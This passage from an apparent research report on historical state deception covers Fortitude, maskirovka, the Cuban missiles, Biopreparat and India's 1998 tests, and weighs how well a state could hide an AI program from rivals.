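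MI5 built up Garbo's reputation partly with true reports that it timed to reach the Germans too late to use. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he wrote that a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. The letter was postmarked well before the landings. His German controllers apologised for the delay and praised the report.

### Radio, bombs and decrypts

The Allies also exploited Germany's skill at intercepting radio signals. German listening stations could locate a British headquarters to within five miles in a few hours, according to a British estimate that Tavares quotes. When a real division moved to its embarkation port, it went silent, and a small team stayed behind and kept sending its routine messages. Elsewhere, operators sent traffic for units that did not exist.

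The Allies also used bombing as a signal. They attacked the defences around Calais as well as those in Normandy, and R. V. Jones, of Jones's dilemma, insisted on two raids against radar stations outside the invasion area for every one inside it. The Army Headquarters Historical Section quotes a German report of 5 June, from the army group defending the Channel coast, that treated the raids between Dunkirk and Dieppe as confirmation of where the main landing would come. This kind of signal diverts bombers from the real target, and Germany found it more convincing for that reason.

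The planners built fewer dummies than is commonly believed. German aircraft could seldom get through the British fighter screen to take photographs, so there was little point in displaying dummy tanks. The planners did place dummy landing craft made of wood and canvas in eastern and south-eastern ports, but wind and rain overturned many of them.

Fortitude was unusual because the Allies could see how Germany reacted to it. Germany encrypted its radio messages with the Enigma machine and believed that nobody could break the cipher. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on earlier Polish work, often read the messages as fast as the intended recipients. The Twenty Committee could therefore plant a report, see how the Abwehr passed it on to Berlin, and learn whether Berlin believed it. The agent could then disown a report the Germans doubted or add detail to one they accepted. German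 questionnaires to the agents also showed what the Abwehr already knew and what worried it. The decrypted report of Hitler's talk with the Japanese ambassador reached the Allies on 1 June, five days before the landing.

Even so, the planners could not be certain that the plan was working, because intercepts covered only what the Germans sent by radio.

### After the landing

The landing surprised the German command. On 4 June the admiral responsible for the Channel coast thought the Allies might be bluffing, and on 5 June Rundstedt reported that he saw no immediate prospect of an invasion. Deception contributed to the surprise, but so did the bad weather, which had made the Allies postpone the attack by a day, and the months the Germans had spent on alert, which had made their warnings less effective.

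MI5 then used the landing to make Garbo more credible. He told his German controllers to listen for an urgent message at 3 a.m. on 6 June. He planned to report that troops near Southampton had received embarkation kit, including vomit bags, and were about to leave for France. The operator was not listening at that hour. Garbo complained bitterly the next day, and his standing rose.

On 9 June Garbo sent the Germans a long message. He said that the First US Army Group had not moved from south-east England, so the Normandy landing must be a diversion to help a coming attack on the Pas de Calais. Mark Dunton writes in *Garbo MI5's most extraordinary double agent* that the message reached Hitler and that German units then stopped moving towards Normandy. According to MI5, Germany kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August. For comparison, it had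 58 or 59 formations in the whole of the west on the eve of the invasion. On 29 July the Germans told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

The planners had to revise the story as real events contradicted it. When Patton appeared in Normandy, they spread a rumour that he had lost his army group for refusing to give up units to Montgomery. They ended Fortitude on 28 September, by which time it had served its purpose.

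### How much did Fortitude change?

Historians disagree about how much Fortitude contributed to Germany's mistake. Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day Deception* that other factors contributed at least as much to the Allied victory, and that the landings could have succeeded without the deception. Craig Bickell has also questioned how much the deception changed German decisions. A HistoryNet column gives two of Barbier's reasons. Allied bombing had damaged French transport so badly that the German Fifteenth Army, which held the coast around Calais, probably could not have reached Normandy in time. The Germans had also expected the landings at Calais from the start, so Garbo at best reinforced what they already thought.

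German records partly support Barbier. Germany lost 500 locomotives in the west between 20 and 28 May, compared with 277 in all of February. Its commanders also argued among themselves about reserves. In January, Hitler agreed with Rundstedt that Germany should use all its forces against the first landing, even if that stripped the rest of the coast of troops. He moved away from this plan during the spring. General Horst von Buttlar of his operations staff later attributed the change largely to the influence of Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the army group on the Channel coast.

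Damaged railways can explain why divisions arrived late, but not why they turned back. Andrew recounts that four weeks after the landings, MI5 told Churchill that Germany had intended to move certain divisions from the Calais area to Normandy. Germany then recalled them on the way or decided not to send them because of the possible threat to Calais.

Rundstedt also seems to have changed his mind. In January he had planned to rush coastal divisions to the point of attack, but MI5 says that after the landing he overruled Rommel's proposal to move divisions there from the Pas de Calais. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*, he cited Garbo's reports in his records of meetings with Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the German high command. However, the January plan had assumed that the German air force could protect troops on the move, and by June the Allies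 controlled the air, so Rundstedt may have had more than one reason to leave the divisions where they were.

The best argument for Fortitude's importance is Germany's inflated count of Allied divisions. The Germans had their own reasons to fear a landing at Calais, but after 6 June that fear made sense only if the Allies still had an army available for a second landing. If 25 divisions had crossed to Normandy and none had arrived in Britain to replace them, the German count of 79 would have left 54 in Britain, twice the real 27. The overestimate would have grown from about 50% to 100%.

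Fortitude therefore probably did not create the German belief that the main attack would come at Calais, but it helped that belief survive the Normandy landings, which were strong evidence against it. Nobody can say how many of the 21 divisions would have stayed without the deception, and much of the evidence for its effect comes from MI5, which was reporting on its own agent. Even if Barbier is right that the Allies would have won anyway, the deception could still have saved many lives.

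### What the deception depended on

Several conditions of 1944 made Fortitude possible, and a peacetime AI program would lack most of them.

The deception had to last for months. The Allied chiefs approved the plan in February 1944 and ended it in September. After the landing, each week the Germans spent waiting for Patton helped the Allies, even if the Germans discovered the truth the week after. The double agents took much longer to prepare, since MI5 had run Snow since the start of the war and Garbo for two years. A covert AI program would need to keep up its deception for years.

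Britain also controlled what left the country more tightly than any trading nation could in peacetime. It restricted letters abroad, and its traffic and security measures in 1944 were strict enough for German analysts to notice them. Some information still got out. The Japanese embassy in Lisbon correctly warned Germany on 15 May that the invasion preparations were in earnest. The Allies also tried leaks through diplomats but gave them up as unreliable. Britain's control of German agents did not extend to those of other countries, and the Soviet Union had a spy inside MI5, the art historian Anthony Blunt. A peacetime security service could not control every customer, investor and former employee of an AI company the way Britain controlled German agents.

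Germany had no regular flights over England, so it relied on agents and radio intercepts, and the Allies manipulated both. Rivals today photograph each other's territory from satellites, so a deceiver must complete the visual part of the deception, which the Fortitude planners left unfinished.

The planners quarrelled, but they worked under a unified command. At a meeting in February, Strangeways tore up a copy of the existing plan and announced that he would write a new one. He could do so because Montgomery backed him, and the staffs that disagreed all served the same alliance in the same operation. A government with firm control over its companies might achieve similar unity in peacetime, but one whose leading developers compete with each other would have much more trouble.

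Of the conditions that helped the Allies deceive Germany, a peacetime state is most likely to misjudge its access to decrypted messages. A government that reads some of its rival's messages today may still miss the ones that assess the government's AI program. The rival may also notice the interception, whereas the Germans never stopped trusting Enigma.

Finally, the Allies lied about a place and a date. The Germans knew what an invasion was and wanted to know where and when it would come, so the Allies could offer a wrong answer that was as easy to understand as the right one. Hiding a technology is a different problem, and the same campaign included a small example. The Allies towed artificial harbours to Normandy so that they would not need to capture a port at once. The German command knew such harbours existed, because the Allies had used them in the Mediterranean, agents had reported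 them, and aircraft had occasionally seen parts of them on the English coast. But the officer who headed intelligence for Rommel's army group wrote after the war that its records had not shown how many there were or how long they could replace a real port. A rival assessing an AI program has a similar problem, because it knows the models exist but has to work out their scale and what they make possible.

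## How did the Soviet Union use maskirovka, and where did it fail?

The Soviet armed forces made deception, which they called maskirovka, a permanent part of their work in peace as well as war, whereas the Allies planned Fortitude for one campaign and ended it within months. Maskirovka covers concealing real forces, imitating forces that do not exist, staging feints and spreading disinformation. These methods overlap with Whaley's ways of hiding and showing, but Soviet officers learned them as practical duties.

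### A standing doctrine

Soviet use of maskirovka ranged from single units to the head of government. At the tactical level, a company hid its vehicles under nets; at the operational level, an army concealed where it would attack; and at the strategic level, the leadership misled foreign governments about its intentions. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002), a study in the CIA's professional journal, describes the central aim of maskirovka as keeping an adversary from discovering Moscow's intentions by deceiving him about the nature, scope and timing of an operation.

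Soviet doctrine treated maskirovka, like reconnaissance and engineering, as a kind of support that every operation needed, so staffs planned it from the start. Professors of military science and specialist officers refined it. Hansen cites a 1979 report in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Army had probably used large-scale battlefield deception more often, and with more consistent success, than any other army. Soviet instructors also taught maskirovka to allies, including the Egyptians who lulled Israel into complacency before the October 1973 war.

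The Red Army used the levels of maskirovka together in its offensive in Belorussia in June 1944. German commanders expected the main summer attack farther south, in Ukraine, and had sent most of their tanks there. Soviet planners encouraged this belief by simulating a build-up in the south with dummy tanks, which they protected with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols to make them seem worth attacking. The assault troops moved towards Belorussia at night and kept off the radio. When the attack came, the German army group in Belorussia had few tanks to meet it and lost most of its strength within weeks.

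In peacetime the Soviet government had less control over its surroundings than in war. Foreign ships passed its freighters, diplomats questioned its ambassadors, and there was no battle to win that would end the need for deception.

### Missiles for Cuba

In the spring of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 145 kilometres from the US. The SS-4 missiles that arrived first could fly up to 2,500 kilometres, and the longer-range SS-5 was to follow. Khrushchev meant to announce the deployment himself in November, once the missiles were in place.

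At first only five officers planned the deployment. They used no typists, and a colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal. From May to October nobody transmitted a message about the deployment, even in code. Couriers carried everything by hand, so American codebreakers had no messages about it to read.

The planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of the Soviet Union, to suggest an exercise in the Arctic. They issued skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas to many of the units bound for the Caribbean. They told missile engineers, who needed a more exact story, that they were taking missiles to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons. One general who had reached Cuba asked why his men had winter clothing. General Anatoli Gribkov of the General Staff told him that tropical kit could have revealed the destination.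 Much of the cover story was therefore aimed at Soviet soldiers, to keep them from leaking the plan.

Ships left from eight ports in the north and on the Black Sea. Crews put tractors and lorries on deck and stored weapons below. They boxed in any weapons that would not fit below, using planks to make them look like part of the ship. They shielded crated missiles with metal sheets to defeat infrared photography. Captains learned their destination from sealed orders opened in the Atlantic, and many ships declared that they were bound for Guinea in West Africa. Radio Moscow said the Soviet Union was sending Cuba machine tools, wheat, farm machinery and some 7,000 tons of fertiliser.

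Some of these measures created clues of their own. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, noticed that ships were declaring less cargo than they could carry and giving false ports of departure. By late August it had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in little more than a month. Some American experts wondered whether the freighter Poltava was carrying ballistic missiles, because it had large hatches like the ships the Soviets tended to use for them. Some of the specialists who flew in ahead of the ships also had weak cover stories. Officers posing as irrigation experts knew nothing about irrigation and had to ask the few real experts for lessons.

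The US therefore knew a large military build-up was under way, and Moscow did not deny it. Soviet officials said the weapons were defensive, which was true of many of them. On 4 September Anatoli Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, assured Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, that the Soviet Union would put no offensive weapons in Cuba. He repeated the assurance to other officials on 6 and 7 September, and the Soviet news agency published a similar statement on 11 September. The first SS-4s had arrived at the port of Mariel on 8 September.

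### Why American analysts judged the missiles unlikely

On 19 September the CIA set out the US intelligence agencies' judgement in *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The agencies believed that the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to deter an American attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. They saw that Moscow could gain a considerable military advantage from basing medium-range missiles there, but thought a submarine base more likely. They judged that either would be incompatible with Soviet practice and with Soviet policy as they understood it.

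John McCone directed the CIA at the time, and *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* puts the reasoning more simply. Missiles in Cuba were thought unlikely because they risked American intervention, unless Soviet policy had changed radically, and nothing suggested that it had. The telegram also records that senior officials knew the new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles might soon prevent American reconnaissance of part of the island. The analysts relied heavily on an argument about Soviet caution when they might soon lose some of their ability to check it.

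True reports of the missiles in Cuba reached American analysts. The lorries carrying the missiles were so large that they knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes in small towns, and people talked. But in earlier months refugees and travellers had sent many false reports, including tales of African and Mongolian troops and weapons hidden in caves. Bayes' theorem shows how these false reports made the true ones weaker evidence. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of missiles at 5%. She expects refugees to report missiles 95% of the time if they are there, and 80% of the time if they are not. After hearing such reports, she should raise her estimate only to about 6%.

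Cuban intelligence seems to have exploited this. According to a former Cuban officer whom Hansen cites, it leaked accurate information through exile groups in Miami that it knew the CIA distrusted. It had also intercepted some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, and in late September it let them go through to the US. The officer says that the CIA ignored them, as Havana had expected. Hansen warns that this is the only published account by a former Cuban intelligence officer, and intelligence services tend to claim that their leaks were deliberate. If the account is accurate, Cuba misled the CIA with true information by releasing it through sources the CIA was unlikely to believe.

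Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's estimates board, defended the September judgement in 1964, arguing that the analysts had gone wrong because they could not believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) drew the harsher lesson that awareness of mental traps is not enough to avoid them. Kent still had a point, because the analysts correctly predicted that missiles would provoke a dangerous American reaction, but wrongly assumed that Khrushchev would see this too. A state that does something unwise can surprise a rival without much deception, and the Soviet assurances mostly confirmed what American analysts already thought.

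### How the secret came out

On 14 October a U-2, an American high-altitude reconnaissance plane, flew over San Cristóbal in western Cuba. In six minutes its pilot took 928 photographs, which gave the US its first confirmation of offensive missiles on the island.

The sites were easy to see from the air. Launchers stood on concrete slabs among fuel trucks, buildings and hundreds of metres of thick cable, with no fences around them. Soviet doctrine called for siting missiles in woods, but Cuba had few forests. One senior official, Sharaf Rashidov, had told the planners that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. Gribkov thought only someone without military experience could believe this, and the deputy prime minister, Anastas Mikoyan, doubted the whole idea of a secret deployment. Their objections did not change the plan. Khrushchev had kept the planning group so small that few people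 could tell him it would not work.

Hansen adds that Soviet units in Cuba lacked maskirovka specialists. The units put nets and tarpaulins over the missiles only after President John F. Kennedy announced their discovery on 22 October.

Moscow also had no feedback from inside Kennedy's government. On 17 October, when Kennedy had already seen the photographs, a Soviet officer brought Robert Kennedy a personal message from Khrushchev that no surface-to-surface missiles would go to Cuba. The next day the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the president that Soviet aid served only Cuba's defence and its peaceful economy. Because Kennedy knew the truth, he learned from these denials that the Soviet leadership was willing to lie to him directly. In late August, Cuban leaders had proposed announcing the deployment to prevent an American overreaction, but Khrushchev had insisted on secrecy.

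The deception hid the missiles for 36 days after they landed, but Khrushchev had needed it to last into November. He agreed to withdraw them on 28 October. The deception hid the size of the Soviet force better. About 41,900 Soviet troops were in Cuba by late October, roughly four times the American estimate. Even with photographs, US analysts also underestimated how quickly a determined state could move. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, written that October, concluded that planning must have begun at least a year earlier, but Khrushchev had decided only that spring.

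An official American inquiry later called the deployment of missiles to Cuba a "near-total intelligence surprise". Its ten-page report never mentioned deception. Hansen believes that analysts who had studied deception could have found the missiles long before the U-2 did, but the first missiles landed at most five weeks before the U-2 flight. Analysts might have used that time to order more flights, which would have helped more than a subtler reading of Soviet statements.

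### The missile bluff

Khrushchev had earlier tried the opposite kind of deception. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite in 1957, he encouraged foreigners to believe that it was producing long-range missiles in large numbers. He boasted that Soviet factories turned them out like sausages. American politicians spoke of a coming "missile gap", and Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

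American agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles Soviet factories would produce. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum for the CIA official Robert Amory, records their forecasts from 1960. Gresham, a military writer, gives the range in the joint estimate of June 1961. By September, new evidence had led the agencies to cut that estimate sharply in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published.

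| Date of estimate | Agency | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | about 50 |

Much of the new evidence came from satellites, which had begun returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. The photographs let analysts identify missile bases with certainty for the first time and recognise others by their resemblance to the test range. The analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. Some evidence also came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West. The low end of the new estimate allowed for only a few launchers, at the test range and perhaps one operational base.

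According to the September estimate, Soviet propaganda had carefully cultivated an image of great ICBM strength. But the propaganda cannot explain why the Air Force expected four times as many missiles in 1961 as the Army and Navy did, since all three had heard the same boasts. Each service had budgets at stake, and the Air Force, which would build most of the American missiles, had the most to gain from a high number. It kept to a higher figure even after the satellite photographs came in. Khrushchev's bluff succeeded partly because some of the people judging it stood to gain from believing it. The problem returned in a different form in 1976, when outside experts known as Team B challenged the CIA's estimates.

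The bluff was also partly true, because Khrushchev had a large missile force, though most of it could not reach the US. The agencies estimated that the Soviet medium-range force had about 250 to 300 launchers, mostly aimed at Europe, and the satellite evidence made them more confident of that number.

Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles probably did Moscow more harm than good. Gresham writes that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted to match the size of the American missile force to the Soviet one, so inflated estimates pushed the American number up. The head of the Strategic Air Command pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the US eventually built. Rivalry between the US services would have produced a large force anyway, so nobody can say how many missiles the boasts added.

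He also lost the bluff quickly. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that after a Soviet surprise attack the US could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets had used. Moscow's arsenal was small, the American one was growing, and its rivals now knew it. Missiles in Cuba were a cheap way to narrow the gap, and according to the October 1962 evaluation they would significantly supplement the ICBMs on Soviet territory. A link between the two deceptions is therefore plausible, though a CIA study (1964) concluded that nobody could be certain of Soviet motives in Cuba.

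Soviet officials kept exaggerating their military strength after Khrushchev. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), they persuaded senior Americans in the 1970s that Soviet forces were superior in chemical weapons. A Soviet general later said his side regarded these weapons as secondary, although it held thousands of tons of them. By contrast, the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program, which was enormous.

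### Biopreparat

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program. In 1972 the Soviet Union, the US and other countries signed a treaty that banned developing, making and storing such weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for inspections. The American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), testimony to the US Congress by a scholar who wrote a history of the Soviet program with Zilinskas.

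At the end of 1971, just before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program. Zilinskas attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, in which the Soviet Union lagged behind the West, and reportedly said the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten drugs. A secret decree in 1971 ordered work on military biotechnology and set up an organisation called Biopreparat. A decree in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The Soviet Union therefore had a real civilian reason to build new laboratories, which made its cover story much easier to believe.

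Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's decision. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the US was still developing biological weapons. American agencies had helped to spread this falsehood through a double agent run by the FBI and the US Army, who until mid-1971 told Moscow that a covert American program continued without the knowledge of the White House or the CIA. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that this deception had not influenced the Soviet decision to expand. Still, the US had disarmed openly and could not convince a rival that expected it to cheat.

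Leitenberg writes that the program eventually spread across 40 to 50 research, development and production sites under Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, health and agriculture. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the history he wrote with Zilinskas, puts the program's staff at 65,000. That would average around 1,300 to 1,600 people per site, no more than many ordinary research institutes or factories employ. The state kept seven or eight plants ready to start production if war seemed near, instead of storing huge quantities of germs. Together the plants could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

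The Soviet government gave each secret activity a cover story, which officials called a "legend". *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes legends with several layers. An outsider who learned that a laboratory was studying a dangerous virus would hear that it was developing a vaccine. A curious local official might hear that the work was secret because it defended the country against biological attack. That explanation drew on a real defensive program, most of whose scientists knew nothing of the weapons work. Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians in the offensive program did not know its overall purpose.

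### What outsiders knew

Foreign governments suspected some of what the Soviet Union was hiding. In 1979 anthrax killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. The US suspected an accident with a weapon, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

By 1985 American analysts had worked out much more. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a memorandum by several intelligence agencies, described a Soviet program to create new biological and chemical agents through genetic engineering. According to the memorandum, secret laboratories reportedly kept small seed cultures, and civilian plants could switch to making weapons from them within days or weeks. This closely resembles the system of standby plants that Leitenberg later described.

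The analysts still could not prove it. They wrote that the program was organised in a way that would let the Soviets limit it to work that could pass as defensive, yet produce enough for weapons within months of starting production. The evidence did not firmly link the new agents to the testing they had observed. More than 75 Soviet institutes and universities were doing genetic engineering or related research, and most of that work could have been legitimate. The same memorandum also treated "yellow rain", a substance that American officials said Soviet allies had used in South-East Asia, as a demonstrated case of biological or chemical warfare. Many scientists have since attributed the yellow spots to bee droppings. Analysts who were right about the Soviet laboratories could thus be badly wrong about a related charge, which gave sceptics a fair reason to doubt them.

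### Pasechnik's defection

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He told British intelligence how large the program was and that it was developing genetically engineered germs. The Spectator (1993) first made his name public more than three years later.

Even Pasechnik could describe only part of the program. The Soviet system divided secrets so strictly that Biopreparat's managers did not know how the high command planned to use the weapons. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that almost everything outsiders had since learned came from people on Biopreparat's supposedly civilian side, and that nobody from the defence ministry's larger program had spoken truthfully about it.

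The Soviet Union continued the deception after Pasechnik defected, and its earlier denials made it harder to stop. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes internal Soviet documents that show officials arguing over what to say next. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the government had said before, and the foreign ministry gave way.

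On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors formally protested. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the party leadership, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a letter that described the program selectively. Soviet officials were now deceiving their own president as well as foreigners. Leitenberg writes that Gorbachev still knew enough to recognise that his repeated denials to Western leaders were false. The first American and British visitors to the laboratories, in January 1991, left more suspicious than when they arrived. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, did not admit that the program had existed until 1992. Three defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

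In Cuba, by contrast, exposure ended the Soviet deployment in two weeks. Kennedy could show photographs to the world and order a naval blockade. With Gorbachev, the British and Americans had a secret witness and raised the matter in private, at a time when they needed his cooperation on Germany and nuclear arms. They found it much harder to make the Soviet Union stop than to learn its secret. President George H. W. Bush did not mention the matter when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989.

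### How closely AI research resembles Biopreparat

Among these cases, Biopreparat is the closest to a covert AI project because it hid inside useful civilian research. The people, equipment and skills that produce a vaccine can also help produce a weapon, just as a model that finds software flaws for a company to fix can also find them for an attacker. An inspector at a Soviet institute might see real medical work, and a visitor to a mixed-use data centre might see only the work done for civilian customers. The Soviet Union also kept capacity in reserve in civilian plants that it could convert, and a state with enough chips could similarly move them from commercial customers to a military project without building anything new.

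A biological laboratory uses little power and looks much like its neighbours, so the Soviet Union could divide its biological weapons program among dozens of unremarkable sites. Training a frontier AI model would be harder to hide this way because it takes far more specialised equipment, much of it from a few suppliers. A state could spread the chips out, but it would still have to obtain and run them.

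Legends would also work less well on AI engineers. A microbiologist growing a resistant strain of plague could believe he was helping to develop a better vaccine, because he saw only his own experiment. Engineers who train a model can test what it can do. They might not know which ministry will use it or for what, so the state could hide the model's purpose from its staff more easily than its capability.

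The Soviet Union also had a legal reason to hide everything. The treaty banned the weapons outright, so admitting to any of them meant admitting a violation. No comparable treaty bans powerful AI models, so a state can admit to having them and hide only how good they are. If a rival finds out, the state can reply that it broke no promise. A state also has less reason to keep an AI model secret, because a model becomes more valuable with use. The Soviet military could store its germs until a war, but a state that left its best model unused would lose much of the benefit of building it, and each use would give outsiders another chance to notice it.

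Insiders may matter most. Soviet scientists needed permission to travel abroad and worked for the state all their lives, and it took 17 years from the signing of the treaty for one of the program's directors to defect. With a constant yearly risk of such a defection, the secret would have had an even chance of lasting that long if the risk was about 4%. Many AI researchers today travel, publish and move between employers. If that raised the yearly risk to 20%, a secret would have an even chance of lasting only about three years.

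## How did India hide its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests?

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 at Pokhran, a military range in the north-western desert of Rajasthan. The government called it a peaceful explosion. India did not test again until May 1998, when it exploded five devices at the same range. The US government had studied Indian nuclear work since the 1950s, but it learned of the first of the 1998 tests from television. India had to hide only the preparations for a test, not an entire weapons program as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons. In 1995, American satellites had caught India starting to prepare a test.

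### The photograph of 1995

Indian engineers started work at Pokhran in November 1995, and American analysts followed their progress in satellite photographs. Burr (2013), a historian at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published emails in which US arms control officials discussed the pictures. The analysts looked for what an underground test needs, such as a mound of earth to seal the shaft and cables to carry measurements from the explosion.

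The satellite pictures were hard to interpret. By 12 December somebody had rearranged the cables, and a day later one thick cable seemed to have become two smaller ones. By 15 December the cables looked different again, perhaps only because the angle of the photograph had changed. Someone called the evidence "clear as mud" in an email. The analysts spotted what was probably a satellite dish at a drill site crowded with trucks. One of them joked that the crew wanted to watch MTV, but the dish may have been part of a system for sending encrypted messages.

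On 10 December, without waiting for clearer pictures, the State Department ordered a protest. A few days later Frank Wisner, the American ambassador, showed a satellite photograph of the range to A. N. Varma, principal secretary to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao. He warned Varma that a test would backfire. President Bill Clinton telephoned Rao, who said that India would act responsibly. The New York Times reported the preparations on 15 December, although the State Department had wanted to keep them out of the press.

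India did not test. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, attributes this to American pressure. But in January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorising one, and Burr concludes that Rao did this. If Burr is right, the US may have revealed its evidence to stop a test that Rao was not going to hold.

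When the US showed India the photograph, it revealed what its analysts looked for. Godson and Wirtz list diplomatic protests among the ways that a government exposes its intelligence methods, and a deceiver normally has to work much harder for such feedback. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), the photograph showed vehicles and test equipment moving around the site. India saw it only briefly. Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey* retells an account by Rao's biographer, Vinay Sitapati, in which Varma asked to keep the photographs for his scientists, but Wisner hugged them and said they were part of his body.

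Even a brief look was useful because Indian engineers now knew that satellites had detected enough of their work in the open that autumn to raise an alarm. They knew everything they had done in the open, so they could hide all of it the next time without knowing which detail had mattered most.

### Seven weeks in 1998

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, had long wanted India to be an open nuclear power. Its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, first became prime minister in May 1996, for 13 days. He authorised tests, and scientists put devices in the shafts, but he called the tests off because his government was about to fall. That August he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The American embassy reported that he and his party would favour a test and that American arguments would not dissuade them.

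In early 1998 the BJP campaigned on a promise to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", which meant adding them to India's arsenal. Vajpayee took office again on 19 March. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive (2001) reconstructs what followed, drawing on *Weapons of Peace*, a history by the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa. On 20 March Vajpayee told two senior scientists, Abdul Kalam and Rajagopala Chidambaram, to be ready to test. On 9 April he asked how long they would need once he decided, and Kalam said 30 days.

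The planners chose to test on 11 May, a date that would not attract attention. India's president, who did not know about the plan, was due to tour Latin America from 26 April to 10 May, and a test during the tour would have put him in an awkward position. Chidambaram's daughter was getting married on 27 April, and guests would have wondered why if he had missed the wedding or its preparations.

Vajpayee's principal secretary, Brajesh Mishra, ran the operation. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, three senior ministers and then the heads of the armed forces learned of it only a few days before the test. One of the ministers was the defence minister, George Fernandes, who said publicly on 4 May, a week before the test, that India should consider exercising its option to make nuclear weapons.

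Army engineers did most of their work on the range at night. They returned heavy equipment to the same parking places at dawn, so that an analyst comparing photographs from different days would conclude that it had not moved. They shaped heaps of sand like the dunes the wind forms there, buried the cables and replaced the plants on top. These measures dealt with the trucks, the mound of earth and the cables discussed in the American emails of 1995.

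The engineers also put camouflage netting over the shafts. This was a questionable choice because, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, some of the shafts may have stood uncovered since the early 1980s, and an analyst might have wondered why somebody was now hiding them.

The scientists travelled to Pokhran in small groups under false names, after telling people they were going to a conference or seminar. At the range they wore army uniform so they would look like maintenance troops in photographs. Kalam became "Major General Prithviraj", according to The Quint. Rediff describes his long hair showing under an odd-sized military hat, which a satellite was unlikely to pick up but a visitor might have noticed. Workers used code words in case the Americans were listening, calling one shaft "White House" and another "Taj Mahal".

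Indian officials meanwhile reassured Washington. Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, raised nuclear testing in Delhi on 14 April, and Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, raised it later with a visiting Indian minister. According to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998), a report for the US Congress, the Indians replied that they were reviewing their whole security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty. Clark reports that Indian diplomats also promised there would be no surprise tests.

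Some of the officials who gave these assurances may have believed them. The American review later found some evidence that not all of India's leaders had known about the plan. Limiting knowledge of the plan to a small circle reduced the risk of a leak, and it may also have allowed officials outside that circle to reassure the Americans sincerely.

The most elaborate part of the story, a diversion that Clark describes at the Chandipur missile range, is also the most doubtful. Chandipur is on India's east coast, more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. India was preparing to test a small anti-aircraft missile there and supposedly moved in extra equipment to make this look like a test of the Agni, a much larger missile that American satellites would be sure to watch. Clark's source is an Indian newspaper report from 15 May, four days after the first tests, when Indian officials had reason to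 boast. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the American review, said he "wouldn't give too much credence to that report".

### 11 and 13 May

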